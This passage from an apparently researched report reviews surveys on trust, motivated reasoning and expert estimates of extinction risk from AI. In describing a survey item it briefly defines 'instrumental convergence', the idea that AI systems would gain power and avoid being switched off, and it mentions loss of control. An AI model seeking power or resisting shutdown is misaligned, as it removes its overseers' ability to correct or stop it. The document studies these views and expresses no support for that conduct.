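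By these estimates, the two effects nearly cancel out in someone who distrusts both government and companies. A person one standard deviation below average on both kinds of trust would be only 0.04 above average in support for slowing AI. Someone one standard deviation above average in trust of government and one below in trust of companies would be 0.50 above average, and someone with the opposite views would be 0.50 below. General distrust may therefore have little visible effect on polls about regulation, even if distrust of one institution matters a good deal.

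Trust in governments is associated with support for slowing AI only when trust in AI companies is held constant. Without statistical adjustments, Americans who trust governments are no more supportive of slowing AI than other Americans, because they tend to trust the companies as well.

The index of government trust also measures more than trust, because two of its three questions are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the estimate for slowing AI fell from 0.23 to 0.09. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the belief that regulation can work, rather than from trust in government. On seven-point scales, respondents averaged 4.8 for the belief that governments can effectively enforce AI rules but only 3.1 for trust in governments.

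Perceived risk was a stronger predictor than any kind of trust. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk was associated with 0.49 more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for bans. When Bullock and colleagues controlled for perceived risk, the estimate for trust in companies halved to −0.14 for slowing AI and disappeared for bans. This fits the explanation that distrust of companies makes people see more danger in AI, which makes them want rules. It would also fit if people feared AI first and came to distrust companies afterwards.

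### A test in seven countries

In a larger and more recent test, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed at least 2,000 adults from online panels in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.28.

The model behind the main result uses all 14,239 respondents and adjusts for country, age, education, income and several other traits. People who considered AI more of a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who considered it more of an opportunity. Compared with low trust, high trust in technology firms added 0.13 points and high trust in government added 0.12.

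Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that neither kind of trust is significantly related to support for regulation. One of their tables marks the figure for technology firms as significant, but it is only 1.7 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. (In a second model, which only separates people who agreed from everyone else, the figure does pass the threshold, and it is still positive.)

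This appears to contradict the American survey, in which trust in companies went with less demand for rules, but the difference probably comes from what the researchers asked and how they analysed the answers. Agreeing that AI requires regulation commits a respondent to very little. Executives such as Amodei have called for rules themselves, so people who trust them have no reason to disagree. A ban on AI smarter than humans, however, would stop several of these companies from pursuing their goal. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked about confidence in technology companies and government in general, not about their handling of AI.

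Lundgren and Tallberg's model holds perceived risk constant. If distrust increases the demand for rules by making AI seem dangerous, the model removes the effect that the theory predicts. Their data do support the theory's first step, that people with less trust see more risk. Perceived risk has a correlation of −0.37 with trust in technology companies and −0.26 with trust in government, close to the American figures. Part of this may come from differences between countries, because they pooled data from all seven, but Bullock and colleagues found the same pattern within one country.

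These relationships are moderate. A correlation of −0.37 means trust in technology companies accounts for about 14% of the variation in perceived risk. Neither survey shows whether the relationship is weaker among people who know more about AI. That comparison would be the most direct test of Siegrist and Cvetkovich's idea.

Perceived risk also explains only part of the demand for regulation. People who called AI neither an opportunity nor a risk wanted slightly less regulation than those who called it an opportunity. A high rather than low level of education made as much difference as being worried, and so did a high income.

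Trust was more clearly related to people's views on who should make the rules. In an experiment within the survey, Lundgren and Tallberg showed each respondent nine pairs of hypothetical proposals and varied their features at random. Respondents were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at people's safety rather than at innovation, and 2.9 points less likely if technology firms rather than government would write the rules. The preference for government rules was stronger among people who trusted government and weaker, but still present, among those who trusted technology companies. These comparisons by trust are only suggestive because Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan them in advance.

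### Distrust of science and belief in conspiracies

Trust in science, like trust in companies, may make AI seem safer. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and found that people with more trust in science worried less about AI. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.17 points less concern, also on a seven-point scale, and 0.22 points more support for developing AI.

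But they asked people whether science "enables us to overcome almost any problem" or creates new problems in place of old ones. This measures optimism about the effects of science on society. Someone with great confidence in scientists could believe their warnings that a technology will create new problems. The finding therefore shows little more than that people who expect trouble from technology also expect it from AI. The combined score that Eom and colleagues used has a similar weakness.

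Palm and colleagues asked mostly about worries close to everyday life, including fake election content, telephone scams, job losses, robot carers and over-policing. Their closest question to existential risk was about robots becoming conscious, so their result cannot show how people who distrust scientists respond to a warning of extinction.

The formula suggests that distrust of scientists should weaken the effect of both their warnings and their reassurances. People who distrust scientists should therefore be less worried than others when scientists mostly warn of a risk, and more worried when scientists mostly offer reassurance. A survey with questions only about science in general will combine these opposite effects.

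Good evidence on how belief in conspiracy theories relates to attitudes to AI is hard to find. Such beliefs could make people more or less worried about AI. Someone who believes that a hidden elite runs the world may see AI as its instrument of control, or may see warnings about AI as its excuse for seizing power. He thinks officials and companies would make the same statements whatever the truth, so a and b in the formula are equal and their statements don't change his estimate of the risk. His views will depend on his prior belief and on the few sources he does trust. People who believe in conspiracies might therefore be no more worried about AI than others on average but more divided among themselves, and a study that compared only averages would miss this.

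### Why countries differ

Attitudes to AI differ much more between countries than between most groups within the United States. The communications firm Edelman found that 54% of people in China embrace AI, compared with fewer than 18% in the United States, Britain and Germany. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that Chinese respondents were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity.

Despite this optimism, China had the highest average support for regulation of the seven countries. It differed from the others in what people wanted the rules to achieve and who they thought should write them. The table's two middle columns come from the experiment and show how many points more likely respondents were to choose a proposal with the first feature than one with the second.

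| Country | Support for regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | Failed attention check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 38% |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 40% |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 43% |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0 | 28% |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 41% |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 53% |
| China | 5.59 | 1.3 | 10.5 | 31% |

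Trust could explain the Chinese results. People who have confidence in their government can welcome both the technology and the state's control over it, because they expect the state to prevent the worst outcomes. Trust explains the results in other countries less well. People in India and South Africa trust technology companies considerably more than government, yet South Africans put much more weight on safety than Indians do.

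Lundgren and Tallberg suggest economic growth as an explanation for China and India. Both have large AI industries and are at an earlier stage of development than Germany or Britain, so their citizens may care more about what AI could add to the economy. Income alone cannot be the reason, because Brazil and South Africa are in the same World Bank income category as China, and people there clearly preferred safety to innovation. A country's own experience may matter more than its income, since people who have seen living standards rise as new technology arrived have reason to expect the same from AI.

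Censorship could produce the Chinese figures in two ways. If state media report the benefits of AI and leave out the accidents, people may sincerely believe it is safe. Or they may have doubts but hide them from pollsters, particularly about something their government promotes. The second possibility is a bigger problem for answers about trust in government than for a choice between two proposals, neither of which criticises anyone. Chinese answers on whether AI requires regulation also varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.00, compared with 1.44 to 1.97 in the other countries. This could reflect broad agreement, or caution about giving an unusual answer.

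The difference between countries could also reflect habits in filling in questionnaires. Chinese respondents rated every proposal in the experiment higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to such habits rather than to greater enthusiasm. Comparisons of how many people in each country "embrace" AI may have the same problem. Making people choose between two proposals largely avoids it, because they cannot favour both. Chinese respondents still showed the weakest preference for safety when they had to choose, so these habits cannot explain the whole difference.

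Careless answers may also distort the results, because random choices pull every preference towards zero. More than half of the Indian respondents failed a question checking whether they were reading the instructions, so India's weak preference for safety might be partly noise. Carelessness is a poor explanation for China, where fewer people failed than in any country except South Africa. When Lundgren and Tallberg kept only the respondents who passed, the overall pattern hardly changed.

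Only about a tenth of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed compare countries, while more than a quarter are about the United States. More international data would help, but even seven countries are too few to separate the effects of trust, economic growth and censorship, since China differs from Germany or Britain in its politics, media and economy. Surveys that followed the same countries over time would be more informative, especially if a serious AI accident damaged trust in some of them but not in others.

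## Motivated reasoning: what it is and how far it explains views on AI

Someone who discounts an AI company's warning may have good reason to distrust the company, or may not want to believe the warning. Psychologists have argued for decades about how often people's wishes distort their reasoning, and the two sides of the AI debate now accuse each other of motivated reasoning.

### How a wish could change a belief

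*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gave what became the standard account, which distinguishes accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Kunda found good evidence that accuracy goals make people think more carefully. For example, people rely less on first impressions when they expect to justify their judgement to others, but only if they know this before they see the evidence.

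People with a directional goal still can't believe whatever they like. According to Kunda, they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. What they want to believe affects which memories and rules of thumb come to mind as they build this case. A student who wants to believe she will do well remembers more of her successes than her failures. She feels objective because she doesn't notice what she has failed to recall.

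An AI engineer who wants his work to be harmless might remember the technological panics that came to nothing, while a campaigner who has staked her reputation on the danger might remember the accidents that experts had ruled out. Both are remembering real events. If Kunda is right, wishes influence people's conclusions most when the evidence is thin enough to support several, and evidence about future AI is very thin.

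The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge ran experiments on how people evaluate arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger and spent longer on opposing arguments, largely to think of objections. Someone who scrutinises only one side can read a balanced set of arguments and come away more extreme.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan added a reason people would want to do this. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she may lose friends if she disagrees with them. She is therefore better off believing what they believe, and Kahan calls forming beliefs this way identity-protective cognition. The group need not be a political party. In a post, Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, doubts that many people define themselves by ideology, and treats political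 outlook as a rough indicator of the groups they do care about.

Kahan and his colleagues found that skill at reasoning can widen the gap between groups. They showed people a table of results that suggested the wrong answer at first glance. People who were good with numbers usually worked out the right answer when the table was about a skin cream, but when the same numbers were about a ban on carrying handguns, they did so mainly if the right answer suited their political side. People who were bad with numbers often got it wrong in either case, so the partisan gap was widest among those who were best with numbers. If this is also true of AI, better education would not bring the public together, and expertise would not protect experts from bias.

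### Why a prior can look like a wish

Kunda acknowledged an objection from critics in the 1970s that people might reach self-serving conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem more plausible, not because they want them to be true.

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) applies a version of this objection to the two most common types of experiment. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its conclusion is politically welcome. In the other, they vary which party endorses the same information. Tappin and colleagues argue that both experiments change more than people's motives. A study that contradicts what people have good reason to believe is more likely to contain a mistake, so it makes sense for them to look harder for one. And if they think their own party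 is usually right, its endorsement gives them evidence that the information is true.

The handgun experiment has the same weakness. A numerate person who already believes that bans reduce crime may recheck a table that shows the opposite and accept one that supports her belief. She would then be using her skill to defend a prior belief, whatever her group thinks. Tappin and colleagues examine this problem in a second paper, *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2020).

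Researchers can separate the effects of wishes and expectations by studying people who want one outcome but expect another. Ben Tappin did this with supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in the 2016 presidential race, in a study that PsyPost describes. Some Trump supporters expected Clinton to win, so a poll that put her ahead matched what they expected but not what they wanted. Most of them gave such polls no extra weight. People were most likely to change their beliefs when a poll favoured the candidate they wanted. This is good evidence that wishes can affect beliefs, at least when people care a great deal about the outcome.

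Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used a different test, which varied the order in which people received information. If people reason correctly, the order in which they learn two facts should not affect what they finally believe. But if the first fact makes them want something to be true, they may interpret the second differently. In their first experiment, they told participants which party's politicians supported a ballot proposition, either before or after showing them reasons for and against it. Endorsements affected how people intended to vote more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. But they had no greater effect when they came first, so there was no sign that party loyalty had distorted how people interpreted the reasons.

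The second experiment randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those who argued in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those who argued against. When they learned their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than people think and arises mainly when people are arguing.

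Two large experiments in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* also suggest that voters use endorsements as a substitute for knowledge. Giving people information about a policy reduced the influence of party endorsements, but getting them to think harder did not.

If these results apply to AI, motivated reasoning is a greater concern among executives, campaigners and commentators who argue about AI for a living than among voters who rarely hear about it. These professionals have usually taken a side before they read new evidence.

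### What a test for AI risk would look like

Researchers could adapt an experiment by the economist Michael Thaler, which Little and Nunnari describe. The experiment needs a question with a known answer that participants are unlikely to know. One candidate is what share of the AI researchers in the survey Alexander cites gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

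Each participant first gives a median guess, meaning a figure that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. She then receives a message that the true answer is higher (or lower) than her guess. The message comes either from a source that is always right or from one that is always wrong, and she has to judge which. Let q be the chance that she has the reliable source. Since she thinks "higher" and "lower" are equally likely to be true, the probability that a message saying "higher" is reliable is

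(q × ½) / (q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½) = q.

The result is the same for "lower". She therefore learns nothing from the message about its reliability, whatever her prior belief. If employees of AI companies trust "lower" more than "higher", and safety campaigners trust "higher" more, their priors cannot explain the difference. In Thaler's experiment, participants tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted.

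This method can't test beliefs about extinction, because nobody knows the true probability. Researchers could instead vary the order of information, as Little and Nunnari did, by promising every participant a bonus that grows with an AI company's share price and telling half of them before they read the evidence on AI risk and half afterwards. Everyone would then have the same evidence and the same financial interest. If those told first saw less danger, the most likely reason would be that the bonus had affected how they read the evidence. A third group, with a bonus unrelated to AI, would help to rule out the possibility that any early interruption has this effect.

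Nobody appears to have published either experiment for AI risk. The evidence on particular motives is much less direct.

### Income and careers

The most familiar accusation is that people who make money from AI play down its dangers. The risk researcher Seth Baum suggested in 2016 that developers may be more inclined to believe AI is good for society when that belief helps their careers.

To examine this idea, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*) surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 people finishing an AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech, most of whom already worked in computing. The surveys ran in April and May 2021. On a five-point scale, the technology workers rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did. The gap was 1.29 points for self-driving cars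 and 0.76 for automating labour, two uses with great commercial promise.

Other results fit the accusation less well. The technology workers were slightly less favourable than the public (by 0.16 points) towards the systems that recommend news, posts and products, which earn the industry a lot of money. They supported government regulation as much as the public did, and "careful management" of AI somewhat more. They were also younger, richer and more often male than the public, and these traits go with support for AI outside the industry too. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

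The survey is also a weak test of whether income from AI affects beliefs, since only 12% of the technology workers worked directly in AI. It asked about benefits, not catastrophe. Even a large and consistent gap could be explained without motivated reasoning, because people who think AI is good for the world are more likely to choose a career in it.

Critics make the opposite accusation against people who warn about AI for a living. A campaigner paid by worried donors could lose her salary and her standing among colleagues if she decided that the risk was small. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers spoke out about the limits of a survey on AI risk, in part because of funding links to effective altruism. Such links justify checking how the survey worded its questions, but they don't show that money shaped anyone's beliefs. People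 who already fear extinction are more likely to take jobs preventing it, just as optimists are more likely to build AI. According to Alexander, researchers without company ties are just as worried, which is evidence against income from AI companies being the main cause of alarm. These researchers may still gain attention and status from raising the alarm.

Each side can plausibly attribute a motive to the other, so the existence of a motive is poor evidence that it affected anyone's views. Better evidence would come from recording researchers' estimates of the risk before and after they move from a university to an AI company or a safety organisation. If their estimates changed only after the move, the explanation could not be only that they chose jobs to suit their existing views, though new colleagues and inside information might still be part of it.

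### Jobs, pride and dread

Some people in the AI safety debate suspect that the wider public sees AI as dangerous simply because it fears change, and losing one's job is an obvious change to fear. But someone who expects to lose her job to AI has a good reason to call it harmful. Her reasoning is motivated only if the fear also affects her views on other questions, such as whether AI could escape human control.

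The available evidence doesn't suggest that this fear explains much. Polls conflict on whether it accounts for young adults' greater pessimism. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that people in manual jobs saw more benefit in AI's effects on work and the economy. They link this to earlier findings that many Americans expect automation to replace somebody else. Self-interest can also affect attitudes without any bias. Hedrih (2026), in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*, reports survey research attributing the gender gap to women's greater general caution and greater exposure to AI-related risks.

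The accusation of professional pride is mostly made against AI researchers who dismiss warnings from outside their field. In *Facing ai extinction* (2023), an essay in New Scientist, one researcher wrote that after several waves of hype came to nothing, most of the field stopped asking what would happen if it succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question again, the researcher wrote, the field was too quick to treat them as ignorant. This is one person's testimony, and the habit it describes need not come from wanting a particular conclusion to be true.

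Lack of knowledge could produce the same dismissals. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that acquiring power and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think that people generally overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). They were also less likely to believe that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, by 29% to 41%. The −0.23 correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and causation may run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

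Dread of extinction is the hardest motive to test, because it could lead people either to dismiss the risk or to dwell on it. The online essay *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x risks from agi* belongs to a line of argument that explains complacency psychologically. On this view, the thought of extinction is so unpleasant that people look for reasons to reject it. But frightened people may also become preoccupied with a danger and notice every sign of it, and dread explains neither reaction if it is used to explain both. Tappin's election study favours the first possibility, since it found that people move more readily towards beliefs they like. However, losing an election is a much more familiar prospect than human extinction, so the finding may not apply. People's arguments do not reveal which fears lie behind them either. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analyses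 what podcast guests said about AI risk and explicitly makes no claim about why they said it.

### Values and group loyalty

Group loyalty is the most researched motive, though little of that research concerns existential risk. Politics predicts some attitudes to AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that Republican officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 supported AI regulation less than other officials did. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes research in which beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divides in North America.

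Neither finding shows that people adopt these views out of loyalty. Republicans are more sceptical of regulation in general, so a Republican official could apply that principle to AI regardless of what his party thinks. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found something similar in the public. Conservatives were less keen on using AI and saw less benefit in it, yet were also less willing to let the government regulate it. But they were more supportive than liberals of using AI to predict crime and in weapons. *Conservatives are more receptive to AI-generated recommendations than liberals, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which conservatives were more willing to take AI's advice on films, music and recipes. A single party line would not easily explain this pattern.

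Kahan's theory predicts more specifically that people's cultural values will shape what they see as risky. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured two of the values he uses. Individualists think people should look after themselves with little interference from society, and egalitarians want more equality between groups defined by race, gender, wealth or power. The researchers also measured general risk aversion and techno-scepticism, which is discomfort with new technology and suspicion of the people who develop it.

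A model using traits such as age, income and political orientation explained 11% of the variation in how much people thought AI would benefit society. Adding the four values raised this to 26%. For support for government regulation, adding them raised the figure from 8% to 20%.

Individualists supported the use of AI more, and techno-sceptics supported it less, as in research on other technologies. But egalitarians and risk-averse people also tended to support it more, the opposite of the usual pattern, so it would have been a mistake to predict attitudes to AI from attitudes to nuclear power. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies.

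These correlations do not separate wishes from prior beliefs. Techno-sceptics, for instance, agreed with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". That belief alone could explain why they were wary of AI, even if they had no group to protect. Another statement, that new technologies are more about profit than about improving lives, measures distrust of the industry.

### Two experiments on party and identity

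Randomised experiments come closer to isolating group loyalty. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic belief with ChatGPT in December 2025 and January 2026. Each held at least one view that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT had three turns to change their minds.

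Before the conversation, one group saw no message. A second group read that AI systems may have biases, but not in which direction. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A fourth read the same message as the third, along with facts about Sam Altman's political donations and statements, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. All the facts were true, since Altman has given money to both sides.

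Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a message and by 0.86 points in the fourth group, so the message reduced the effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The shorter message about training data reduced it by 23%. Without a message, 34% of people completely abandoned their belief, compared with 22% in the fourth group. The general warning about bias had no detectable effect, which suggests that people were reacting to the mention of the other party rather than simply becoming more careful.

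People in the fourth group also wrote and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning best, because people who had simply stopped trusting ChatGPT might be expected to lose interest. But the message gave people reasons for both distrust and hostility, which is the problem Tappin and colleagues identified. People who think a source may be slanted can sensibly question it to find out.

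Two further results make ordinary distrust at least as plausible an explanation as motivated reasoning. The message had no larger effect on strong partisans or on people who were especially hostile to the other party, even though they have the strongest party identities to protect. It also had an effect whether or not a person's own party favours the mistaken belief. Democrats became harder to persuade both when they were defending rent control and when they were defending tax cuts, and loyalty to their party's positions would explain the rent control result better than the tax cut result.

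The experiment shows that political attacks can make AI less persuasive, though most of its persuasive effect remained. It did not measure views on the dangers of AI.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, deals with attitudes to AI itself. Wang plans to recruit 600 to 800 people, who will first say what consequences they expect from AI. Wang will then randomly assign them to reflect on their membership of an economic group, to reflect on their membership of a cultural group, or to do neither. Finally, they will divide $100 among four organisations that address different economic and social consequences, and answer questions about policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The trial is due to run until 1 November 2026, and its registry entry gives no results.

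Participants state their expectations before the reflection, so the trial can't show whether thinking about their group changes their beliefs about AI. It may show that a factory worker gives more to job retraining after thinking about other factory workers. That would mean her priorities had changed without any distortion of the facts.

The trial may also be too small to detect moderate effects. With 800 participants, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.49 standard deviations in how identity groups respond. The stronger message in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shifted beliefs by only 0.22 standard deviations. If the trial finds no difference between groups, that will not be good evidence that identity is unimportant.

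### From climate and vaccines to AI

The Cultural Cognition Project lists climate change, gun control, nuclear power, fracking and the HPV vaccine as issues on which identity-protective cognition divides people. Applying this explanation to AI risk extrapolates from those issues, which differ from AI in important ways.

Researchers can compare each group's beliefs about climate change with what nearly all climate scientists accept. But experts disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, so researchers have no agreed figure against which to measure anyone's bias. Americans had also spent years learning which side their party took on climate change. In October 2025, Democrats and Republicans still hardly differed in how much risk they saw in AI, so party loyalty can explain little of the variation in those views.

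This could change if the parties take opposing positions, and comparisons between countries might then help. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (Pennycook et al., 2021) treated the pandemic as a natural experiment, because similar countries faced the same crisis with much less political conflict over it than the United States. Similarly, if Americans split by party over the danger of AI while Canadians with similar values did not, American politics would explain the split better than values alone. Researchers would still have to find out whether Americans were protecting their identities or believing different sources.

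Researchers have shown that values and politics predict support for using and regulating AI, and that accusing a chatbot of partisan bias makes it less persuasive. They have not shown that income, pride, dread or loyalty changes anyone's estimate of existential risk from AI.

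## What experts agree on and why they divide

A voter who can't judge the danger of AI herself, and who suspects that both sides have motives, might reasonably ask what most experts think. The answer depends heavily on which experts she asks and what she asks them, whereas on climate change she would get a fairly clear answer.

### Who counts as an expert

The people with the best knowledge of the most capable AI models work for the companies that sell them, and some of them are very worried. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of their estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said roughly 50% but gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly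 said 70% within three years, assuming that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Averaging these figures would be meaningless because their time frames and assumptions differ. They also come from people who chose to speak out, so they are a poor guide to what quieter colleagues think.

University researchers have less money at stake than researchers at AI companies, but often less access to the newest systems. Safety researchers have studied AI risk most closely, but many took up the subject because it already worried them.

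The big surveys avoid choosing between these groups by inviting people who have published papers on AI. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which invites researchers who have published in leading conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that 352 people answered in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest edition. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Its sample was broader, drawn from people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server, including scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it.

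Both methods mostly reach academics. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts probably hears from too few people at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for respondents.

### The chance of extinction

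AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. Alexander cites this survey. On its general question about the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% a year earlier.

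The median doubled, but opinion moved much less. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a median tends to stay at 5% for a while and then jump to 10%. Portfolio combines the results of three versions of the question. Of the 1,489 people who answered, 51% put the chance at 10% or more. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been lower. The margin of error on that 51% is about 2.5 points, so sampling error alone could have put the median at 10%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave high figures, with 26% saying 25% or more.

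The wording of questions about extinction risk affects experts' answers somewhat. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of such a question, one of which covered only the next hundred years. Its *FAQ* reports a median answer of 5% or 10% for each version. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that survey, reports that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

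Answers about timing are far less stable. In the latest edition, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right. Differences in definitions and wording may account for part of the 56-year gap, but AI Impacts cannot fully explain it. This inconsistency is a reason to treat the same researchers' extinction estimates as rough guesses too.

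Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some required respondents to assume that machines had already overtaken people. If many unworried researchers also declined, the published figures are too high.

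AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that this happened on a large scale. The 2023 invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part to warn others about AI, and their median was also 5%.

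A simple calculation shows how much selective response could matter. Suppose researchers who put the chance at 10% or more were twice as likely to take part as everyone else. They made up 51% of respondents, so their share of all the researchers invited would be

(0.51/2) / (0.51/2 + 0.49) = 34%.

Even with that substantial correction, a third of the field would still give at least a 10% chance to something like extinction. The survey is therefore good evidence that more than a fringe takes the risk seriously. Nobody has shown that AI researchers are good at forecasting unprecedented events, so their answers are weak evidence that the true risk is 10%.

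### One worry or many

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities because this treats them as able to see the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. The team instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

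The 3% figure partly depends on how they sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately, although someone who fears losing control of AI is worried about much the same thing. Adding these would bring the total to about 8% at most, which is still a small minority. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of disaster in the distant future and worry more about fake videos at the next election.

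AI Impacts found the same order of concerns when it asked about specific scenarios. In its latest survey, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

The two teams also dispute each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate for their survey, but AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both figures are based on the same 99,516 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues counted the 7,595 people who started the survey, while AI Impacts seems to have counted only the 4,260 whose answers were analyzed. On the stricter count, AI Impacts had higher response rates in its own surveys, with 15% in 2023 and 8% in the latest edition.

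Newer surveys have smaller samples and use different definitions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but "catastrophe" included any loss above $100 billion, which a single bad cyberattack might cause. The same article cites an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. Estimates vary so widely with the definition used that an expert estimate quoted without one is hard to interpret.

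The most recent poll is also the weakest. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible, and 33% somewhat plausible, that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, while 8% found this not at all plausible. With so few respondents, the margin of error is up to 10 points even if the sample was random. The poll still matters because the larger surveys were finished well before the attack on Hugging Face.

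### Why AI has no climate-style consensus

AI researchers largely agree that safety research deserves higher priority, as Alexander pointed out. But respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey split almost evenly on how fast AI should develop over the next five years. According to Portfolio, 34% preferred a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted much slower development rose from 5% to 9%, but experts don't broadly agree on a pause.

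Doubting AI risk is different from denying climate change, although campaigners sometimes compare the two. Climate scientists agree that human emissions are already warming the planet, and they have evidence from thermometers, satellites and ice cores. Human extinction caused by AI would be a future event with no precedent. Forecasts of how much damage climate change will do by 2100 are a fairer comparison, and climate researchers disagree about those too.

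The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change can publish a consensus because the research supports one. Governments have backed a similar report on AI, the International AI Safety Report, but an expert panel can't create a consensus that experts haven't reached.

Still, a lack of consensus about AI risk is no reason for complacency. If half of an engineer's colleagues saw at least a 10% chance of a bridge collapsing, she would close it even if the other half disagreed. The analogy is imperfect because engineers, unlike AI experts, have seen many such failures and know how to estimate the odds.

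### Does knowing more make experts worry more?

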